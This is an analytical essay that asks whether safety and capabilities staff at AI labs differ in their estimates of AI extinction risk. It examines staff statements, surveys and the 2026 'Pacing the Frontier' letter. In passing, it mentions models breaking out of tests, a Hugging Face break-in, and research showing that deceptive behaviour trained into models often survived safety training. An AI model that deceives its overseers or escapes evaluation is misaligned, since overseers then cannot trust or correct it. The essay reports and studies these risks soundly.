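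If senior staff really are more concerned about risk, exposure could be the reason, since they sit in more meetings and see more of the results, although tenting at OpenAI suggests that seniority doesn't give access to everything. Hiring could equally be the reason. Dario Amodei reportedly worries that recent recruits join Anthropic for the money, though this account comes from a single unnamed source (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). If people who joined in 2021 arrived with an average risk estimate of 20% and those who joined in 2026 arrived with 8%, senior staff would be more concerned even if nobody had learned anything at work. Departures also affect the comparison, because long-serving staff may be more or less worried than the colleagues they started with, depending on who left.

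Senior employees generally hold more equity, so if owning shares makes people play down the danger, they should sound calmer than junior employees. Marks reports that they sound less calm. Either the financial incentive to reassure is weak, or something stronger outweighs it. Critics of the labs argue instead that frightening talk advertises how powerful the product is and so raises the company's value, but that fits badly with Coxon's account. In the resignation post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private.

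Coxon also doesn't fit the seniority pattern well. KEYT calls him "relatively junior", and Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. One worried junior employee can't disprove a general pattern. But he had worked on training at two labs over three years, so his rank was a poor guide to how much he had seen. A better test would compare people hired in the same year for the same kind of work who have since risen to different levels.

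### Which way the comparison errs

Colleagues at one lab are exposed to similar large facts, such as roughly how capable the newest models are and that some have broken out of tests. What they see from day to day differs much more, and almost by definition it depends on their role. If seeing mostly failures raises the safety group's average risk estimate by 6 points, and seeing mostly repaired bugs lowers the capabilities group's by 1, then exposure accounts for 7 points of a 17-point gap. The argument by elimination, which treats exposure as equal within a lab, would attribute all 17 to selection and incentive.

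Timing can have the opposite effect. If a new model is alarming and the people training it see it first, their risk estimates rise before the safety team's do, and the gap looks smaller than it will a few months later. A survey taken during that period would understate the effects of selection and incentive. But the period ends when the safety team gets the model, whereas the difference in attention lasts as long as people keep their jobs. On balance, a comparison that assumes equal exposure probably overstates the effects of selection and incentive, though by an unknown amount.

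A lab could test this with modest effort by drawing a few hundred records at random from everything its models did in a month and having both groups read them. It would explain how it drew the records and ask for risk estimates before and after. If the gap between the groups' estimates shrank, part of it had come from what people usually look at. The lab would need to design the survey carefully. When Anthropic used a staff survey about its models as evidence in a risk report, METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

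## What lab staff say about the risk

Outsiders know the views of lab staff mostly from posts, interviews and video testimonials. Many of these date from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted researchers across the industry to say publicly how worried they were, a few of them with numbers.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post alongside others by staff at the big labs. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) records two much higher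 figures, one from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Klainerman got Williams's figure from a cryptocurrency news site.

| Person | Position | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% | Zeteo |
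| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Human extinction | Not given | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% | Axios |
| Marcus Williams | Researcher, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction | Three years | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
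| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | Not given | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | September 2026 | Human extinction | Not given | 10% is "reasonable" | Zeteo |

Hubinger and Nanda gave only minimums. Someone who says "above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, so nobody can average these figures or use them to rank the people who gave them. Nanda also didn't specify a time period. If he meant "ever", his claim is weaker than Hubinger's, which covers only ten years.

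Williams's figure of a 70% chance over three years assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow down. It works out at about 33% a year, which makes him look like the outlier, since exactly 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. But if he thinks governments and companies are as likely as not to act, and that acting would bring the risk down to 10%, his overall estimate is 40%.

Anthropic is the only lab in the table with two entries, which come from people in different jobs. The entries don't show which man is more worried. Amodei, the chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going really badly, which could happen without human extinction. The other entry is a 10% chance of extinction. Amodei's figure implies a higher extinction risk than that only if extinction makes up more than two fifths of the bad outcomes he had in mind. He also gave his figure in 2025, before the incidents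 of summer 2026.

### Worry without a number

The people who lead model training have mostly expressed concern in words. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta named chief scientist of its superintelligence lab in 2025, added a comment to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter by lab employees. He wrote that labs are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric, and that this will bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the same letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. It also quotes Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

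These statements show that senior capabilities staff take the danger seriously, whereas a simple explanation based on incentives would predict that they deny it. But the statements don't tell us how likely any of them thinks a catastrophe is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calling a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", a claim that many people who disagree about the odds could all accept.

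The word "could" is just as imprecise in reports about colleagues' views. According to Axios, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. Anna Wang, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June 2026, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Ruth, who puts the risk at 1%, believes that too. If every engineer at Anthropic agreed with Ruth and every safety researcher agreed with her colleague, who puts it at 20%, all three statements would still be accurate.

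Some staff are plainly worried but decline to give a number, so a list of numerical estimates leaves them out. Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was anybody's guess whether people would end up with cancer cured, with no jobs or "maybe all dead". Drake Thomas, at Anthropic, said he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of getting out alive. That shows how much he values reducing the risk, but he could say the same whether he put the risk at 5% or 50%.

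Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI years ago and joined its board in September 2026, came closer to giving a number. Axios quotes him as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but only under that condition. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That statement gives a rough timeframe and sets no condition, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 20%.

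Christiano gave much more exact figures in 2023, after he had left OpenAI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within that time at 46%. Each is an honest answer to the question of how likely doom is, so a journalist could make him seem more or less worried by choosing which one to quote.

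No estimate in the table is below 10%. The best-known low estimate from a lab's research leadership comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, who put the risk below 0.01%, lower than that of an asteroid strike. His view shows that someone can spend years near the top of a large AI lab and remain unconcerned. But LeCun worked at a different company from Hubinger, with different models, and had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Their disagreement may therefore reflect differences in employer and background theory as well as job.

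Some safety researchers at labs may think the danger is small without having said so publicly. Those who worry mainly about scams or biased outputs had little reason to join a public argument about extinction.

### Colleagues with the same job

Job alone doesn't determine how worried people are. Jan Leike and Hubinger have both led alignment research at Anthropic, but Leike sounds more optimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. In September Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

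Leike and Hubinger agree on more than their tone suggests, since both consider alignment unsolved. Leike has long put his hopes in an intermediate step, in which researchers would train a model about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that they can trust it, and have it do most of the work of aligning its successors. A person could think that step is going well and still agree with Hubinger that there is no plan for superintelligence, because the model is meant to help write one.

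Leike and Hubinger seem to differ mainly over how reassuring the good behaviour of present models is. Leike treats progress with these models as a reason for optimism. In November 2025 Hubinger argued that the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems that understand a task better than their supervisors do, had mostly not arrived yet. On that view, good behaviour now is only weak evidence about later models.

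Neither statement contains a probability. Leike's best-known estimate, a range of 10% to 90% that he gave in 2023 while at OpenAI, doesn't help because nearly all of it is compatible with "above 10%". The dates of the statements also matter because the break-in at Hugging Face happened after Leike's and before Hubinger's.

The remaining disagreement can't come from the difference between safety and capabilities work, but it could come from narrower differences in the researchers' daily work. Hubinger spent years deliberately training models to be deceptive to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception, and it often didn't. Another alignment researcher at the same company may have had much less experience with this kind of work.

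If two people with the same job at the same lab can differ this much, a difference between one engineer and one safety researcher is very weak evidence that their jobs explain it. Only averages over many people can show that the job matters.

### Who volunteers a number

The estimates that staff volunteer can't give us those averages, because people choose whether to speak. Imagine a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 put the risk at 20% and 800 put it at 2%. The true average is 5.6%. Suppose 5% of the more worried group post their estimates and 0.5% of the others do. Readers then see ten estimates of 20% and four of 2%, which average about 15%.

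The same filter can hide a gap between the two groups. If people in either job speak up only when they put the risk at 10% or more, engineers' and safety researchers' posts will look alike, even at a lab where most engineers put it at 1%. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, sounds just like an alarmed safety researcher, which may be why the public heard from him.

The way journalists and campaigners collect statements also favors people who are worried about AI. Nanda's figure comes from testimonials gathered by Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety. The Jerusalem Post, which carried a Reuters report on the project, describes it as an attempt by people worried about AI to tell the public why. Zeteo set out to list experts who were warning about AI. Hubinger's statement was a reply agreeing with Coxon's warning.

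Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event about existential risk had, before it began, a median estimate of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment in the 40–60% range. Published AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The study lists several other possible reasons for the difference, including a change in the wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Even so, a difference of about 45 points is a reason to be cautious about inferring the views of a lab's staff from those who choose to talk about risk.

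Some pressures lower public estimates instead. Coxon said that executives soften their language for the press. Years earlier Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, suggested that scientists may understate a risk because calling it small but worth attention sounds sober, while calling it likely makes them sound like cranks. If he is right, people should give higher estimates anonymously than in public. The evidence at the time was mixed. An anonymous survey that Bensinger ran in 2021 produced higher estimates than most earlier ones, but three other anonymous surveys produced lower estimates than his. The pressure may have changed since then. Hubinger's post, which gave a two-digit number, drew 40 million views within about two days.

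### What the surveys measured

Bensinger's survey comes the closest of these to showing what lab staff think, though it is now mainly of historical interest. He sent it to people who researched long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and three other organisations, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

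The survey separated technical safety researchers from strategy researchers, who study policy and how AI development might unfold. It had no separate group for people who make models more capable, so it doesn't show how their views compare with those of safety staff. Respondents in broadly the same line of work still disagreed widely. The median was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI, and a difference between safety and capabilities roles can't explain that 44-point gap. Selection is an obvious possible explanation, because MIRI attracted people who already found the problem very hard.

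OpenAI's figures also show that some people who studied long-term risk there gave estimates well below those of their colleagues. The mean was about 21% and the median was 26%. Since half the answers were at 26% or higher, the lower half must have averaged about 15% or less. Both halves must have been small, since only 27 respondents named an employer.

Another survey from the same period went to more organisations but left out OpenAI and DeepMind. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and 5% for one within the next 50 years. The definition included deliberate misuse, so the answers should if anything have been higher than in Bensinger's survey, yet they were much lower. Part of the reason may be that the answer menu offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can lead respondents to think low answers are normal.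 The two surveys also reached different people, and the median of a group this small can vary a good deal by chance.

The long-running AI Impacts surveys are far larger and cover researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace (2022) reported that in the 2022 round, the median chance of human extinction from AI was 5%, while the median chance of extinction because people fail to control AI was 10%. One person couldn't consistently give both answers, because the second outcome is included in the first. Grace explains that different people answered the two questions, and that the median was near the divide between 5% and 10%. A quarter of respondents gave zero to an older question about extremely bad outcomes, so some researchers are unworried and will say so when asked.

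In the 2023 round, answers to the question that the Harvard organisers later adapted had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This 13-point difference from wording alone is nearly as large as the invented 17-point gap between safety and capabilities staff.

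People also choose whether to answer surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the AI Impacts questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. It reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of the framing. If other sceptics did the same, the published average is too high. Worried researchers might also have skipped the survey because they were busy, but they had less reason to object to the questions.

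Recent surveys have mostly asked about outcomes other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged 18 of the risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single very bad cyberattack might meet the financial threshold. A headline about a 10% chance of AI catastrophe would make the experts seem to agree with Hubinger, but someone could accept all their judgments and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

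In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they think is the largest number so far. They wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected what researchers believe. A survey of the whole field can show this without revealing much about any one company. If 2% of the respondents worked at one lab, for example, that would be about 80 people, perhaps 15 of them in safety. If their estimates varied as much as in the earlier example, chance would typically shift the measured gap between the two groups by almost 6 points.

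*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their views on policy don't show how high they think the risk is. An engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% may want to slow down because 2% is intolerable, while a colleague who puts it at 20% may oppose slowing down for fear that a less careful company would take the lead. The overall figure also doesn't show how colleagues at the same lab differ, and Field's survey of 111 experts didn't separate them either.

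### What a survey of one lab would need

A useful survey would have to ask everyone the same precise question, such as the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 90% of humanity before 2037. To separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about danger, it should also ask for the probability that someone builds superintelligence by that date, and the probability of the catastrophe if they do. People should type in their own numbers instead of choosing from a menu. It would also help to ask each person for two answers, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes their colleagues' views into account. If the gap between safety and capabilities staff is much smaller on the second answer, they already know about the disagreement and give each other's judgment some weight.

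The lab should invite all its technical staff and use personnel records to sort them by their main work before anyone sees the answers. If estimates vary as much as before, about 90 answers from each group would reduce the chance error in the gap to 3 points. That would require replies from nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff, and perhaps from almost the whole safety team at a smaller lab.

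Unequal response rates would be harder to fix. Suppose 80% of safety staff answer, and the average risk estimate is 25% both for them and for those who don't answer. Only 40% of capabilities staff answer, with an average of 12%, and the rest would have averaged 4%. The survey would show a gap of 13 percentage points when the real gap is almost 18. The organisers could check for this by offering a random part of the staff a much larger reward for replying. If more of them answer and their average is lower, those who usually don't reply are less worried.

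Staff also need to believe that their managers won't see their answers. Even with names removed, a job title and a start date can identify someone on a team of four, so an outside organisation would have to hold the data and publish only group figures. These should include the full spread of answers as well as the averages. If one engineer in a group of 20 puts the risk at 70% and the other 19 put it at 1%, the mean is about 4.5% and the median is 1%.

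The survey would have to stay separate from any campaign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers at several frontier labs would walk out together if enough of them signed, with a survey as one stage of the project. That could be a sensible way to organise a walkout, but an engineer who thinks the danger is small has little reason to answer a survey that might help close the company.

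If the lab runs the survey itself, managers may not want to publish an awkward result, particularly before a stock-market listing. The lab would need to promise, before anyone answers, that the outside organisation can publish the figures whatever the result.

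## Who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI development

Staff at several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. More than a thousand people signed it, and many gave a job title. The letter is the nearest thing to a count of opinion inside the labs, but it differs from a survey because everyone who signed agreed to the same text, and nobody recorded who saw it and declined to sign.

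### What the signatories asked for

The signatories say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools to slow everyone down together don't exist. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't specify what the tools would be.

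The signatories give no probabilities and never mention extinction. They also do not ask anyone to pause, or even to slow down now, though some of the coverage suggested that they did. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, says top staffers are urging the government to slow AI development. Senator Sanders came closer when he wrote to the heads of the labs and called the proposed mechanism "a pause button", since having a way to pause does not mean using it.

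The vague wording helped to attract signatures. Thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without thinking it was time to slow down or endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose criticism the post reproduces, disliked this vagueness. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while signatories would have in mind machines that replace humanity. The letter can still work as a campaign despite this ambiguity, but it is a poor measure of opinion because someone who fears a wave of hacking and someone who expects extinction can both sign it.

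### How many signed, and from where

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on launch day lists 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total was 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the letter the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 on 30 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August. In September, Fortune (2026) still reported more than 1,300.

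About 86% of the people who had signed the letter by 2 August did so by the end of the first day. Many had probably heard about it from colleagues before it came out. Bloomberg had already reported that it was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The list of signatories therefore depends partly on who knew the organisers or had a colleague who did.

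The campaign also seems to have concentrated on prominent people, as thezvi notes, so the many senior names may not support Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees worry more. If the organisers worked harder to reach chief scientists than junior engineers, chief scientists would be overrepresented even if everyone worried equally.

On the evening the letter launched, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, tried to estimate what share of each company's employees had signed it. He searched the letter's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn.

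| Employer | Signatories in the launch-day copy | Share of all signatories | Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – | – | – |

The headcounts are the least reliable part of these signing rates. LinkedIn counts everyone who lists a company as their employer. That can include contractors and people who left without updating their profiles, and it misses staff who have no profile. Another count for 2026 gives OpenAI 4,500 employees, less than half the LinkedIn figure, which would make its signing rate 7.8%. If LinkedIn's figure for Anthropic is too high by the same factor, Anthropic's rate would be about 23%, so correcting only one company's headcount would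 make the comparison misleading.

The signatory count and headcount behind Google's rate also describe different groups. Trask labelled the row "Google / DeepMind", and the headcount is far too small for the whole of Google, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Searching a web page for a company's name may also overcount signatories, because the name can appear in comments too, although Trask's totals are close to those in the launch-day copy.

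Anthropic probably had the highest signing rate of the three. It supplied about 200 more signatures than OpenAI and is the smaller company, according to LinkedIn. But this difference between employers doesn't show how engineers and safety researchers at either company compare.

### What the job titles show

Some of the industry's most senior capabilities staff signed the letter, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Signers from the safety side included Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google; and Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researchers who disagreed about how well alignment was going.

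People who train models also signed the letter, so support for slowing AI development isn't limited to safety staff. At least six of OpenAI's signatories had "pretraining" in their job titles, including the lead for pretraining systems and the technical lead for pretraining data. Other signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic gave reinforcement learning as their field.

Safety staff may still have signed at a higher rate than capabilities staff, for example if half the safety staff signed and only a twentieth of the capabilities staff did. Checking this would require the number of signatories in each role and the total number of people in that role.

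Most entries on the list don't show whether the signatory works on safety or capabilities. Anonymous signatories gave only an employer, and many named ones gave no title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which labs use for researchers and engineers of every kind. Nicholas Joseph is listed under that title, and only his comment shows that he leads pretraining at Anthropic. No title is listed for Leike or for Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training and signed several weeks before he resigned. The list also includes recruiters, account executives and a labour economist, who belong to neither group.

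The share of safety staff who signed is easiest to estimate for OpenAI, because Zico Kolter testified that it had about 200 such staff. At least 18 of OpenAI's signatories had titles that mention safety, alignment or preparedness. That would be 9% of the safety staff, nearly three times Trask's rate for the whole company.

But 9% is only a minimum. Leo Gao, whom The Next Web calls a safety researcher, is listed as a "Member of Technical Staff", and there may be dozens more like him. Trask's company-wide rate also includes sales and office staff. A proper comparison would use only capabilities staff, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its teams. The six signatures from the pretraining team would be 10% of a team of 60 but only 1% of a team of 600. Safety staff could therefore have signed at about the same rate as pretraining staff or at nine times their rate.

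### What people wrote beside their names

By the end of launch day, 70 signatories had added a personal comment. These show more variety than the shared text.

Among safety staff, Gao described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote more calmly that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and that they will eventually hit problems they need more time to solve. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

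David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, sounded more frightened than Perez. Clyde was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and worried that the world might not negotiate one in time. Joseph, who has a similar job at Anthropic, wrote only that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down. So the two pretraining staff differ about as much as Gao and Perez do.

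The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that people who signed the letter don't necessarily agree with each other. Jeremy Hadfield, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, did not think the current pace of development was dangerous yet, but signed because faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but still preferred a plan researched in advance to one improvised in a crisis.

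Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". That fits Hadfield and Sawyer well enough, but it describes Clyde poorly. He wanted a slowdown soon and signed a milder request because broad agreement on it seemed a useful step.

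The comments hint that people in each role pay attention to different things. Joseph, who heads a pretraining team, writes about models taking over infrastructure work, code optimisation and experiment design, which he would see in that job. Perez writes about safety teams running out of time. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. All three made the same request, each based on evidence close to their own work. If that is typical, unequal exposure to such evidence need not always make safety and capabilities staff disagree, since seeing research accelerate gave Joseph a reason to want a way to slow it too.

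The seventy people who wrote something are only 6% of the launch-day signatories, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to write. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

### What a signature reveals

Signing carried little risk for most people at Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Its chief executive signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told journalists OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Employees who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer, and they promised nothing about their own work. The OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in November 2023 risked much more.

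The request is also compatible with an employee's financial interests, because it would slow rivals too, so the employee's company need not fall behind. The Next Web reports that critics see such letters as attempts by leading companies to keep competitors out, but calls the charge unproven. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies could simply stop. The signatories say in the letter that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone, which may be a sincere answer but also suits their interests.

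Signing may have taken more courage at Meta than at Anthropic. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A Meta engineer's signature is therefore probably better evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic. But only 62 people at Meta signed, and some of them work far from model training, including a content producer and an engineer in the virtual-reality division.

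A modest request also attracts people who think the risk is small. Ruth, who puts the risk at 1%, could sign as sincerely as her colleague who puts it at 20%, and readers would not be able to tell from the signatures that the two estimates differ by a factor of 20.

Some signatories also hold much stronger views than the letter expresses. Axios quotes a later blog post in which Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The July letter couldn't have shown how strong his position would be, because everyone signed the same text.

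The total number of signatures is a poor guide to how worried the signatories are. Suppose a fifth of a lab's staff are very worried. If 15% of them sign, along with 8.5% of everyone else, the overall rate is 9.8%, the same as Trask's figure for Anthropic. In that case, 31% of signatories are very worried, and the rest are taking a sensible precaution. If instead 25% of the very worried sign, along with 6% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 9.8%, but 51% of signatories are very worried.

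Not signing is even weaker evidence of how worried someone is. In those two examples, learning that someone didn't sign lowers the chance that they are very worried from 20% to 19% or 17%. Nine in ten employees didn't sign. Some may never have seen the letter, and others may avoid petitions or fear attention from governments and journalists. A few may have found it too weak, as did Soares, who is outside the labs.

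Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were not among the named signatories on launch day, but their absence did not mean they were opposed. Axios reports that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, and one of Hassabis's own researchers mentioned in her comment that he had publicly supported the ability to slow down. SmarterX lists Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories, and both joined after the first day.

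A lab could work out its own signing rates by role in an afternoon, at least for the named signatories, because it knows which team each of them belongs to. It would be better to have an outsider do this, because staff who learn that their managers have sorted signatories by team may hesitate to sign another letter.

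## How people sort themselves into safety and capabilities work

Nicholas Joseph was leading pretraining and Ethan Perez was leading an alignment team when they signed the July letter, so their comments can't show what either man thought before he took the job. If people worried about AI risk apply for the safety jobs, safety and capabilities staff will disagree from the day they start.

### Three routes into a role

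The most familiar way people end up in safety or capabilities work is by choosing it. A lab might advertise one job keeping training runs going and another testing models for deception, and an engineer who could do either picks the one that seems more important.

Hiring managers also influence who joins each team. Someone hiring for a safety team may ask which dangers a candidate takes seriously, and may reject even a good programmer who finds the subject silly. A manager on a training team may worry that a recruit who is frightened by AI risk will object to a launch.

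Transfers between teams can produce a gap in risk estimates even if the lab hires without regard to anyone's views. Suppose the safety and capabilities teams each have 100 people, of whom 30 put the risk at 20% and 70 put it at 2%, so both teams average 7.4%. Over three years, 20 people with the higher estimate move from capabilities to safety, and 20 with the lower estimate move the other way. Although nobody has changed their mind, the safety team now averages 11% and the capabilities team 3.8%.

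Each route should produce different results in a survey repeated over several years. The last row of the table shows the results to expect under the rival explanation, that the job itself changes people's beliefs.

| Cause of the gap | Before hiring | Soon after joining | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's choice | Applicants for safety jobs are already more worried | The same gap | About the same gap |
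| Hiring manager's choice | Applicants for both jobs are alike, but the people who get offers differ | A gap as large as the one between people with offers | About the same gap |
| Internal transfer | No gap | No gap | A gap by current job, but none by first job |
| The job changes beliefs | No gap | Little or no gap | A gap even among people who never moved |

A researcher would need the views of rejected applicants to separate the effect of who applies from the effect of whom managers hire. If 40 people apply for safety jobs and estimate the risk at 12% on average, but the five who get offers average 20%, the manager's choices have added to any gap that already existed between safety and capabilities applicants. The lab would have to collect these estimates confidentially, because a candidate who wants a safety job has a reason to sound worried in the interview.

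The effect of transfers is easier to check. A lab could group the responses to its latest survey by the first job each person held there, which would make the gap in the example above disappear.

### Why people take one job or the other

Some safety staff clearly chose the work because they were already worried, like the recruits Hao describes who came through online safety forums. Interviews with safety researchers are limited evidence of how common this is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with safety experts. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. But McLean approached only people who were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and asked them what would happen and what to do about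 it, not why they had entered the field. Their answers are consistent with people choosing safety work because they were worried, but also with people becoming worried after they took the jobs.

Lab researchers in general have more varied motives than a split between worried and unworried people would suggest. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs, both friends and strangers, off the record for about an hour each. In a June 2026 podcast with Qureshi, Sun described several reasons they build advanced AI despite its dangers. Some are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, some think it will arrive whatever they do, and some want to secure their own future before machines take most of the jobs.

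Only the optimists need a low risk estimate to take a capabilities job. A researcher who thinks AI is inevitable could put the risk at 20% and still see no point in staying away. Sun also met a few influential people who didn't seem to mind whether humans stay in control, though Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs. Such a person could think humans are very likely to lose control and not be worried. Sun didn't break the interviews down by role, so they show which motives exist but not how often each one leads to a safety or capabilities job.

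Status also affects who applies. Sun says that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley and that it keeps impressionable young people out of safety work. That could widen the gap between the two groups. In a hypothetical pool of 100 recruits, 60 put the risk at 2%, 20 at 15% and 20 at 30%. If everyone above 10% chooses safety, the safety group averages 22.5% and the capabilities group 2%. If the stigma then leads the 20 people at 15% to take capabilities jobs instead, the safety average rises to 30% and the capabilities average to about 5%, so the gap grows from 20.5 points to almost 25. The effect may be small in practice, since Sun thinks technical safety work has been fairly well insulated from the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risk.

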